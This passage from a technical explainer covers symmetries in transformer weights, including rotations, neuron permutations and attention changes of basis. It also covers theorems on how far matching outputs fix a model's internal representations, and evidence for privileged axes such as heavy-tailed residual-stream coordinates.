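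LayerNorm also allows a change that RMSNorm does not. If every layer and the unembedding receive the residual stream through a LayerNorm, as in GPT-2, the LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries before they use it. A layer could therefore add any amount along the all-ones direction without affecting the output. A probe might still find a pattern along that direction, but the pattern would not influence what the model does.

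Two features of real models can complicate folding the gains into the matrices that follow them. Some models use the same table to embed tokens and to score them at the end. Folding the final gains into the scoring matrix makes it differ from the embedding table, so the software has to store both. The derivation also assumes that each layer normalises only its input. If a model also normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the stream, no matrix follows those gains to absorb them, and a general rotation becomes a re-description.

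### Feed-forward units

Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which rules out nearly all of the changes of axes that the residual stream allows. Reordering the neurons always leaves the output unchanged. If we swap two rows of the first matrix, along with the matching entries of its bias and the matching columns of the second matrix, the layer adds up the same contributions in a different order.

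Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, show that training preserves this symmetry too. Random starting weights are as likely in one order as in another, and the usual update rules treat all neurons alike, so reordering the neurons at the start leads to the same final model with its neurons reordered. Training is therefore as likely to produce a reordered copy of a model as the original. An algorithm that set each neuron's learning rate by its number would be an exception. Zhu and colleagues use this symmetry to detect copying. Independently trained models should agree on the numbering of their neurons only by chance, and a test based on this identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture.

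Which other changes leave the output unchanged depends on the nonlinear function. With ReLU, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. This stretches the space along the neuron's axis, which changes angles and cosine similarities between points. A negative c fails because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. For tanh, an S-shaped function, Zhao and colleagues list sign flips instead, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, allows neither scaling nor sign flips. It turns 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 1.95, but scaling would only work if it turned 2 into 1.68. In a GELU layer, only the order of the neurons is arbitrary, which is a fairly strong reason to take its neurons seriously as axes.

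Llama and many similar models use gated units, which multiply two numbers. One is the gate, σ(g · x), where σ is usually a smooth function called SiLU. The other, u · x, is a plain weighted sum. Their product multiplies d, a column of the output matrix, so the unit adds σ(g · x)(u · x)d to the stream. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying u by a nonzero number c and dividing d by c leaves the output unchanged, as long as the gate stays the same. Suppose the gate is 0.5, the weighted sum is 4 and one entry of d is 3. The unit then adds 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6 to that entry of the stream. With c = 2, the weighted sum becomes 8 and the entry of d becomes 1.5, so the unit still adds 0.5 × 8 × 1.5 = 6.

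Kim uses only positive values of c, but negative ones work equally well, since 0.5 × (−4) × (−3) is also 6. A gated neuron's large positive activation in one copy of the model can therefore be a large negative activation in another, so its sign can be interpreted only together with the sign of the output weights. The gate can't be rescaled this way, because scaling the input of SiLU or GELU doesn't scale the output by the same factor.

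### Attention heads

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. From each token's vector x, a head computes a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the values. It then multiplies the average by a matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream.

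Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot product, so for any invertible matrix A, we can replace W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K. With A = diag(2, 1), the query (3, 1) becomes (6, 1) and the key (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), but their dot product is still 7. Averaging the values is linear, so we can also replace W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ for any invertible B. Each head can have its own A and B, and we can also reorder the heads.

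For almost all weights, these are the only changes that leave a single attention layer's function unaltered. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds when all the matrices have full rank and no two heads compute their scores in the same way. The theorem covers one layer with fixed inputs, so it doesn't rule out changes that involve several layers at once, such as a rotation of the stream.

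Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, removes much of the freedom to change the axes of queries and keys. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the difference between the query's and key's angles. Suppose that difference is 90 degrees for some pair, with q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1). Rotating k by 90 degrees gives (−1, 0), so the pair adds −1 to the score. The change with A = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate of q and halves that of k, so q becomes (2, 0), k stays (0, 1), and the pair adds −2 instead.

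Changing axes with A leaves the output unchanged only if applying A before or after each of the position encoding's rotations gives the same result. Tran and colleagues prove that, again for almost all weights, this allows only one rotation and one scaling for each pair of entries. For a head whose queries have 128 entries, the number of free parameters in A drops from 128 × 128 = 16,384 to 64 × 2 = 128. The change of axes for values and outputs keeps all its free parameters, since the position encoding isn't applied to them. An older scheme, which adds a position vector to each token before the first layer, doesn't reduce the number of free parameters.

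Rotary encoding gives a query's coordinates some meaning. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, which fixes both the pair a coordinate belongs to and that pair's share of the attention score. Which coordinate within a pair is larger remains arbitrary. In a head without rotary encoding, the grouping into pairs is arbitrary too.

Many recent models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. The heads in such a group must then use the same A and B. Kim points this out, as do Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) in *Privacy from Symmetry*.

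### The permitted changes side by side

| Part of the model | Changes that leave the output the same | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers in a row | Any invertible matrix between them | The product of the two weight matrices |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | One rotation, shared by all layers | Lengths, distances and angles between states |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, unconverted | One shared rotation that keeps the all-ones line in place, and any shift along that line | Lengths, distances and angles after mean subtraction |
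| ReLU neurons | Reordering, and a positive scaling of each neuron | Whether a neuron is active, and the ratio of its activations on two inputs |
| Tanh neurons | Reordering and sign flips | The size of each activation |
| GELU neurons | Reordering | The activations themselves |
| Gated neurons with SiLU | Reordering, and a nonzero scaling of the ungated factor | The gate's value, and the unit's contribution to the stream |
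| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix per head | Attention scores |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | A rotation and a scaling of each pair | Attention scores, and each pair's share of them |
| Values and outputs | Any invertible matrix per head | What the head adds to the stream |

"What the head adds to the stream" is fixed as a vector, though its coordinates still turn with any rotation of the stream.

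The table covers changes that leave the output unchanged whatever the weights are. A particular model may have more. For example, if a ReLU neuron is never active, its outgoing weights can take any values.

Adding the same vector to every token's row in the unembedding also leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged. It shifts every token's score by the same amount, and Zhao and colleagues list it as a symmetry because a common shift doesn't affect the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. The scores themselves do change, so this is a symmetry only if "output" means probabilities. A researcher who finds a direction that raises the score of "Paris" should check whether it raises the scores of all other tokens too.

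### Checking a symmetry numerically

Algebra shows that a change of axes leaves the output the same for every input, but mistakes are easy to make when applying the change to a real model with dozens of layers. To catch such mistakes, Kim's procedure runs the original model and the altered copy on a set of inputs and records the largest difference in any output score and the share of predictions that flip. Both must run without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons in some models during training. Kim also turns off TF32, a low-precision mode of graphics processors, because it adds rounding errors.

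Kim's sample code rejects a change of axes if any score moves by more than 0.01 or if more than 0.1% of predictions flip. In his own tests, none of the classifiers' predictions flipped. Only one language model test had any flips, with 0.05% of GPT-2 Large's predicted tokens changing, which he attributes to limited precision.

Those limits are loose enough to let a small mistake through. A more sensitive test is to repeat the comparison with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, compared with about seven for 32-bit numbers. Rounding errors then shrink by many orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a mistake in the algebra or the code stays about the same size. The test should also fail when the symmetry is deliberately broken, for instance by leaving one matrix unrotated. If it still passes, the inputs or the limits are too weak. The hidden states should also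 have changed from h to Dh, because if the software silently failed to apply the change, the outputs would match exactly.

When a change of axes that should preserve the model's output alters it, the likely causes are normalization gains that weren't folded into the weights, LayerNorm's mean subtraction, a bias still in the old coordinates, a shared embedding table, and rotary encoding. Rotations are the safest choice for a first test because they don't magnify rounding errors. A matrix that stretches some directions far more than others can magnify these errors enough to make a valid change appear to fail.

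Once the copy passes, the interpreter can run the intended analysis on both versions and compare the findings. Kim did this for a common method that ranks the importance of attention heads by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Kim proves that choosing c separately for each head can produce any ranking. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the top three heads in the original and the top three in the copy typically had only one in common.

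In one case, Kim used the rankings to choose 22 heads to remove from ELECTRA, a text model trained here to judge film reviews. The original and the copy made identical predictions before pruning, and their lists of heads to remove differed in four heads. After pruning, accuracy was 50.92%, close to guessing, with the original's ranking and 94.84% with the copy's.

Kim chose those scalings himself, and eight public models he examined were much closer to balance, needing factors only between 0.84 and 1.08 to even out their paired weights. But mild scalings also led to a gap of 18 percentage points after pruning on a paraphrase recognition task. Ranking the heads by removing each one and measuring the effect on the output gave the same top three in all 66 tests, as expected of a measurement that uses no hidden coordinates. However, a consistent ranking isn't necessarily useful. Another of Kim's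 remedies, which balances the paired weights before taking gradients, always chose the same heads in both copies, but removing them could still harm accuracy.

### Compression, quantisation and privacy

Engineers use these symmetries to choose convenient coordinates. SliceGPT, by Ashkboos and colleagues, shrinks a model by deleting entire coordinates of the residual stream. In the stored axes, deleting just a few columns with the smallest norm raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, into the thousands. SliceGPT therefore first rotates the stream so that its axes follow the principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, but the last coordinates then carry so little of the signal that deleting them does limited damage.

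The best directions differed from block to block, but a symmetry permits only one rotation for the whole stream. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore used a re-description, giving each block its own rotation and inserting a matrix into the stream between blocks to convert from one set of axes to the next. This adds some computation, but less than the smaller matrices save.

Slicing away a quarter of Llama 2 70B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.32 to 4.60. On question-answering and reasoning tasks, the sliced Llama kept 96% of its original performance, while OPT 66B kept 99% and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. A little further training raised Llama to 99% and Phi-2 to 90%.

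Rotation helps quantisation for another reason. When one entry of a vector is far larger than the others, a 4-bit grid with only 16 levels must stretch to reach it, and the small entries fall between the levels. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes (8, 0) into (5.66, −5.66), which makes the largest entry smaller, so the levels can be closer together. *QuaRot* (2024) applies this idea to language models, after folding the gains into the neighbouring weights. *La RoSA* (2025) chooses rotations that allow many activations to be set to zero, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for axes in which the weight matrices are easier to compress. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) runs the optimiser in rotated coordinates during training and reports that it learns 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as the widely used AdamW.

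Yukhimchuk and colleagues use a rotation as a secret key. A user computes the embeddings of a prompt and sends them to a company's server, which runs the rest of the model. Anyone who intercepts ordinary embeddings can look them up in the public table and read the prompt. If the user rotates them first and uploads matching weights, the server can do the whole computation without receiving the original coordinates. In tests with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of tokens that an attacker could narrow down to ten candidates fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%. To make the rotation exact, they replaced each normalisation's gains with a single number, and perplexity rose by 0.4% after fine-tuning. They don't claim cryptographic security, because the server still has access to everything that a rotation preserves, including the vectors' lengths, the distances between them and the attention scores.

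## Proving how much of a representation training fixes

A symmetry changes a model's hidden coordinates without changing its output. The converse question is how different two models' representations can be if the models give the same probabilities for every input, perhaps after training from different random weights. The answer depends on the form of the model, and if that form is unrestricted, the representations can differ almost without limit.

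### Why the form of the model matters

Statisticians encountered this problem in independent component analysis (ICA). ICA assumes that an unknown mixing function f turns independent hidden variables s into the data x = f(s), as when two microphones each record a blend of two voices. The task is to recover s from x alone.

If the mixing is linear, whether the hidden variables can be recovered depends on how they are distributed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that a rotation remains undetermined when the variables are Gaussian, but not when they are non-Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian variables with equal spread form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Two independent uniform variables fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on a corner, and a point with the largest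 possible first coordinate must have a second coordinate of zero. The new coordinates are no longer independent, so independent component analysis can rule them out.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this fails when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. For example, people's heights and weights are related, but we can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. By the test of independence, height is then one of the true hidden variables. Swapping the roles of height and weight makes weight one too.

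Knowing the distribution of the hidden variables doesn't help either. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, use the example of a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre. Suppose it turns every point of a round Gaussian cloud by 90 degrees times that distance. Each ring of points turns onto itself, so the distribution doesn't change. But the map isn't linear, because it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, 0) to (−2, 0), while a linear map that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) must send (2, 0) to (0, 2).

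This result does not apply to classifiers and language models, because their final hidden state affects the output only through dot products, however complicated the rest of the network is.

### The proof for the last hidden layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the state at the last hidden layer, with d entries. In a language model, y is the next token and g(y) is its row of the unembedding. In a classifier, y is a label. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form.

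Let a second model, with functions f′ and g′, give the same probabilities for every input and output. The denominator doesn't depend on y, so it cancels when we divide the probability of one output a by that of another output b. Taking logarithms gives

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

The left side is equal in the two models, and therefore so is the right:

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

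This is one linear equation for the d unknown entries of f′(x), so we need d of them. Choose d pairs of outputs, and let their difference vectors form the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).

If L′ has an inverse, this gives f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A depends only on the output vectors, so the same A converts f(x) to f′(x) for every input x. If L also has an inverse, so does A. The proof does not depend on how either model computes its representation, so one could be a transformer and the other a recurrent network.

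For a small example, let d = 2 and let there be three tokens. The first model has the output vectors (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "blue" and (0, 0) for "green". The second has (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Comparing "red" and "blue" with "green" gives

f′₁ + f′₂ = f₁ and 2f′₂ = f₂.

A prompt with the state (3, 1) in the first model must therefore have the state (2.5, 0.5) in the second, and a prompt with the state (1, −2) in the first must have the state (2, −1) in the second.

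For many current language models, the matrix A probably can't be just any invertible matrix. If the model ends with RMSNorm and we fold the gains into the unembedding, every final state has length √d, so all the states lie on a sphere. A has to send the first model's states to points on the same sphere. Only a rotation does that, unless those states also lie on another ellipsoid around the origin. Two such models with exactly equal outputs would then differ at the last layer by at most a rotation, which the residual stream already allows.

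Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches the result the theorem predicts. They measured this with canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of states perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. In a simulation with 18 classes and states made of two numbers, the correlation reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation rose with more training, more data and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192).

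They also ran about 2,000 sentences through the four public sizes of GPT-2. The last layer's states correlated more strongly between models than those of three earlier layers. This fits the theory but tests it only weakly, because the theorem assumes that the models have equal widths and output probabilities, and these four differ in both.

### The diversity condition

The requirement that L and L′ have inverses is the diversity condition. Producing d independent differences takes at least d + 1 outputs, whose vectors must not all lie in a flat subset of fewer than d dimensions. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) state the condition for a single model, whose output differences and hidden states must each span the whole space. The requirement on the hidden states ensures that A has an inverse even if we know only the second model's width and probabilities.

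Suppose a model represents each prompt as a state of two numbers and can answer only "yes", with the output vector (1, 0), or "no", with (0, 0). The log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities equals the state's first coordinate, and the second coordinate has no effect on the answer. If three prompts have the states (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) in this model, they could have the states (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, −3) in another model that gives identical answers. No linear map relates the two models, because a linear map that sends (1, 1) to (1, 5) must send (2, 2) to (2, 10). Someone who studied only the first model might report that the three prompts lie on a line, although they don't in the second.

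Language models easily have enough outputs to constrain every dimension of the last hidden layer. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions. Image classifiers often have too few outputs. ResNet-50, for instance, maps 2,048 dimensions to 1,000 ImageNet labels, so its output can constrain at most 999 dimensions of the last hidden layer, leaving at least 1,049 free.

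*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about language models that feed their final state back into the network instead of first choosing a token. Even a perfect next-token predictor can have states that vary in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. This variation doesn't change ordinary text scores, but it may influence the computation once the state is fed back in.

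Marconato and colleagues prove a version of the theorem without the diversity condition. Suppose all states have the form (a, b, 0) and all output differences have the form (u, 0, w). The dot product of a state and an output difference is au, so only the first dimension contributes, and a model with one-number states could give the same probabilities. Marconato and colleagues call the number of contributing dimensions the model's effective complexity. Two models with the same probabilities must have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map connects the contributing parts of their states, even if one model is wider. The rest of each state can be distorted in any way.

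### Which linear patterns all equivalent models share

An interpreter usually wants to know whether some pattern found in one model would also appear in others with the same outputs. One well-known pattern is that the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" differ in the same direction as those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the contributing part of the space, Marconato and colleagues show that this happens exactly when, for some nonzero number β and in every context,

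log [p(easy)/p(easiest)] = β × log [p(lucky)/p(luckiest)].

The equation contains only probabilities, so models with equal probabilities either all have the pattern or all lack it, but only within that part of the space. Elsewhere, the two difference vectors may point in unrelated directions.

The same holds for what they call relational linearity. Let s be a text and q a question about it, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the question linearly if some fixed matrix B and vector b satisfy

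f(s followed by q) = Bf(s) + b

for every text, at least along the directions that distinguish the relevant answers. A linear probe on f(s) can then predict how the model would answer, although the question isn't yet in the prompt. If a second model has f′ = Af, substitution gives

f′(s followed by q) = ABA⁻¹f′(s) + Ab,

which is linear again. When diversity fails, the argument still works if the directions involved lie in the contributing part.

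The transformation A doesn't preserve right angles in general. In the example with three colours, A sends the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are 135 degrees apart. The model's outputs alone therefore can't justify a claim that two concepts are independent because their directions are perpendicular.

Marconato and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't explain why researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the main directions of variation. These plots use whole vectors, including any parts that don't affect the output. Large distortions in those parts would dominate the plots, so the distortions must be small in the models concerned. This may be because the models satisfy the diversity condition, or because training and architecture favour undistorted solutions, but the theory doesn't determine which.

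### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input is

Σ p(y|x) × log [p(y|x)/p′(y|x)],

summed over the outputs and then averaged over inputs. It is zero only if the models agree, so one might expect a tiny KL divergence to imply nearly linear agreement between the states. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that it doesn't.

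Their construction permutes the labels. For example, a classifier might have two-dimensional states and four labels whose output vectors all have length ρ. The vector for "cat" points east, "dog" north, "ship" west and "truck" south, and each image's state is a vector of length 1 in the same direction as its label's output vector. A second model swaps the output vectors and states of "dog" and "ship". The cat and ship states are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second. Any linear map would keep them opposite, so no linear map turns the first model's states into the second's.

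For a cat image, the first model's scores are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "truck", and −ρ for "ship". The second model swaps the scores for "dog" and "ship". With ρ = 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. With ρ = 9, the probability is 99.98% and the divergence is 0.0011, but the first model makes "dog" about 8,100 times as likely as "ship", and the second makes "ship" more likely by the same factor. The identifiability proof relies on such ratios, but they barely affect the KL divergence because it weights each output by its probability.

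When Nielsen and colleagues raised the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the states never exceeded 0.001. Similarly, in training, if every input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss without having linearly related states.

They found something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional states trained on CIFAR-10. The images of each label formed a cluster, but the trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly equal. Ten labels also have to crowd together in a plane. The experiment shows that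 clusters do get permuted in practice, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in wide models.

To repair the result, Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that gives unlikely outputs the same weight as likely ones. For each output y, they divide each model's log p(y|x) by the standard deviation, over inputs, of that model's log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), where y₀ is a fixed reference output. This puts the two models on a common scale. The mismatch for y is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the difference between the two scaled values. The distance is essentially the largest mismatch over outputs, or over inputs when inputs and outputs swap roles.

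If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, ignoring linear changes, is at most 2dε on a scale from 0 to 1. For the pairs with permuted labels, the distance stayed at about 1.32 no matter how small the KL divergence became.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. It is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 for two-number states but about 0.00012 for states of 4,096 numbers. Even the CIFAR-10 models with two-number states were too far apart for it to apply. In small synthetic tasks, however, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar states, and the two were correlated even when the models were much too far apart for the bound to apply.

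A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), obtains a similar guarantee from the distance between the models' scores before the softmax. It also shows that a small KL divergence is enough if every probability is at least some minimum τ. But that bound contains the factor |log τ|/√τ, which is about 46 for τ = 0.01 and about 13,800 for τ = 0.000001. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, many tokens will have probabilities below one in a million.

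### Recovering the causes of the data

Two models can agree perfectly and both misrepresent the world. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, two classifiers may share a direction that mixes cows with grass, and a theorem about their agreement won't separate cows from grass.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger kind of result, in which the network recovers the variables that generated the data. The proof assumes that an injective function produces each input from a hidden vector z of length 1. Each class c has a centre v_c, also of length 1, and its hidden vectors form a round cluster with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight all the clusters are. If there are enough centres and they are sufficiently spread out, a network that reaches the lowest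 possible cross-entropy loss has states that are a linear transformation of z.

Under these assumptions, if all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c given z proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This has the form exp(f·g), with the true variables z as the hidden state and κv_c as the output vectors, so Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies. The spread of the centres satisfies the theorem's diversity condition. The hidden state of any other model with the same probabilities must therefore be a linear transformation of the true variables.

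How much of a representation training fixes depends heavily on the shape of the clusters. Suppose instead that there is one hidden number z, and that two equally common Gaussian classes are both centred on zero, with variances of 1 and 4. The log-ratio of their probabilities is then 0.69 − 0.375z². An optimal classifier needs only z², so it doesn't have to distinguish z = 2 from z = −2.

Reizinger and colleagues confirmed their theorem on simulated data that met its assumptions. They also found that models trained on simple classification tasks recovered the known factors in a standard set of artificial images up to a linear transformation, and that linear probes could read proxies for such factors from ImageNet models. The last finding is weaker evidence, because a probe can succeed in reading a factor even if the whole representation is not a linear function of the true factors.

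Assumptions about the world hold only approximately, and the conclusions of some identifiability theorems fail when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with mixing functions made of flat pieces. According to earlier theory, Gaussian variables mixed by such a function can be recovered up to a linear transformation. But enough flat pieces can approximate the distance-dependent rotation as closely as one likes, and the resulting data look almost the same as unmixed data. When Buchholz and Schölkopf started a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, at the correct solution for such data, training moved it to a plain rotation of the data.

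They obtain a more robust result for mixing functions that nearly preserve small distances, where the recovered variables match the true ones up to a linear map and a small error. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, relax a different assumption, that separate parts of an observation are independent once the hidden variables are known. In a chest X-ray, how deeply the patient breathed in affects several regions, so those regions stay related even if the disease state is known. Li and colleagues give conditions for exact recovery and bound the error when those conditions fail. However, their basic guarantee permits any smooth invertible change of the hidden variables, so it separates disease from breathing without fixing the axes for either.

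### What to assume about a trained model

For a real language model, the safest coordinates at the last hidden layer are the log-ratios Lᵀf(x). Any model with the same probabilities has the same log-ratios, so a claim such as "moving the state along this direction doubles the odds of 'Paris' against 'Rome'" doesn't depend on the axes used to store the state. The claim describes only the model's behaviour, and the direction need not correspond to any cause in the world.

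How firmly the outputs fix the rest of the state depends on the unembedding matrix. Its singular values, computed after subtracting the average row, measure how strongly the matrix responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions. If any of the d values is zero, the diversity condition fails. Very small values are also a warning sign, because an error of size δ in the log-ratios can become an error of δ/σ in the state, where σ is the smallest singular value of L. If σ is 0.01, two models whose log-ratios differ by 0.01 may have states that differ by 1, even after the best linear conversion.

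Earlier layers have weaker guarantees, because the layers that follow can undo a curved change of coordinates as well as a linear one. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to these earlier layers and finds that training nearly fixes their states, up to rigid motions such as rotations and shifts. The result assumes limits on how much the network stretches or compresses distances, which would be hard to verify for a large transformer.

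A similar loss after retraining doesn't justify assuming that the states are similar. The direct check is to fit a linear map from one model's states to the other's and measure its error on fresh prompts. The error on the prompts used for fitting can be uninformative because, with 2,000 prompts and states of 4,096 numbers, a linear map will almost always fit perfectly, even if one of the models is untrained.

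## Testing whether the model's own axes are special

Training may favour some directions in a model's hidden space even when the model's outputs don't determine its axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives a table of word embeddings as an example where training favours no direction. No dimension of the table differs in kind from any other direction, so researchers have to construct the directions they care about, for example by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". A basis is privileged if there is pressure for features to align with it. Features often don't align even then, so showing that an axis is special doesn't show that it is meaningful.

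### What can single out an axis

Several parts of a model and its training can treat some directions differently from others:

- An elementwise activation function such as ReLU or tanh acts on each coordinate separately.
- Normalisation gains multiply each coordinate by its own learned number. We can fold them into the next matrix after training, but during training each gain responds to a single stored coordinate.
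- The unembedding reads the final state along one direction per token. These directions need not follow the stored axes. If the model reuses its embedding table as the unembedding, or if its developers freeze that matrix, the directions can't turn freely to follow a rotation elsewhere in the network.
- An optimiser may set a separate step size for each weight.

Adam is the usual example of such an optimiser. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v, and changes the weight by about −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. At the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient. If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), plain gradient descent (SGD) moves them along −(3, 1), while Adam moves them along −(1, 1) on its first step.

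Turning the axes by 45 degrees, as in the first section, changes the gradient's coordinates to (2.83, −1.41). SGD still takes the same step. Adam moves along −(1, −1) in the new coordinates, which is −(1.41, 0) in the old ones. Adam's path through weight space therefore depends on the axes in which the software stores the weights.

### Units against random directions

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units of an image classifier with the images that lay furthest along random directions. They found the random directions as interpretable as the units. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They counted the units whose activity matched labelled parts of images, then rotated the axes, counted again and found fewer. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, describes the question as far from settled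 but sees an emerging consensus that networks tend at least somewhat to align concepts with neurons.

The second test is probably stricter because it counts matches to a fixed list of labels, while people can find a theme in almost any small set of images. Rotation is a good control because it keeps all the information in the layer and changes only the axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would replace separate car and cat detectors with mixed ones like Olah's, and the matches to both car and cat would get weaker.

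Anyone repeating the comparison should give units and random directions the same number of attempts and not tell the judges which is which. Bird also notes that the 2017 method used only positive activations. It would miss a unit that represents something by taking large negative values.

### Heavy tails in the residual stream

The residual stream should have no privileged basis, since rotating it along with the surrounding weights leaves the output unchanged. A feature that points in a random direction should have about 1/√d of its size in each of the d coordinates. But Tim Dettmers found outlier dimensions in large transformers, coordinates with values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues also found them in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch of about 131,000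 tokens.

A cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which shows how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a state with entries xᵢ and mean μ, it is

mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]².

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent Gaussian samples, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If the kurtosis of a model's activations, averaged over many tokens, is much higher than 3, this suggests a privileged basis.

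A state with 999 entries drawn from a standard Gaussian and one entry of 30 has a mean square of about 1.9 and a mean fourth power of about 813, so its kurtosis is 813/1.9², or roughly 225. A random rotation spreads the large entry across all the coordinates, adding or subtracting about 30/√1000 ≈ 0.95 at a typical one, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. Elhage and colleagues likewise found values far above 3 along their model's stored axes and almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating the same states.

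This control also catches mistakes in the code, because the rotated kurtosis should be close to 3 for any model. States with very large norms at the first token can dominate an average, so it helps to compute the kurtosis with and without them. A kurtosis of 3 on the stored axes doesn't prove that they are ordinary, since privileged features could themselves have Gaussian activations. Published values are also hard to compare, because some researchers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, and others average over inputs before they compare coordinates.

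Rotating a trained model by its symmetry removes the heavy tails without changing its predictions. The states still extend as far in the same directions relative to one another, but those directions no longer line up with the stored axes. The outlier direction is therefore part of the computation, but its alignment with a particular coordinate, such as 743, is a result of how training went.

### Why Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam

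The first candidate cause of the heavy tails was LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and gains depend on the stored axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a normalisation that has a single scale and treats all directions alike. The tails were at least as heavy as before.

Another hypothesis was that limited numerical precision makes it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating the finished model should have harmed it, but the loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds. The researchers then trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one at each point. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3.

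In the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when the states were rotated back into the axes that the layers' weights used. In the model with independent rotations, only slight tails remained. The effect therefore seems to build up when many layers work in the same axes. Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the strongest remaining explanation, but they had not trained a model without it and didn't claim to have proved it.

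### Later evidence about the optimiser

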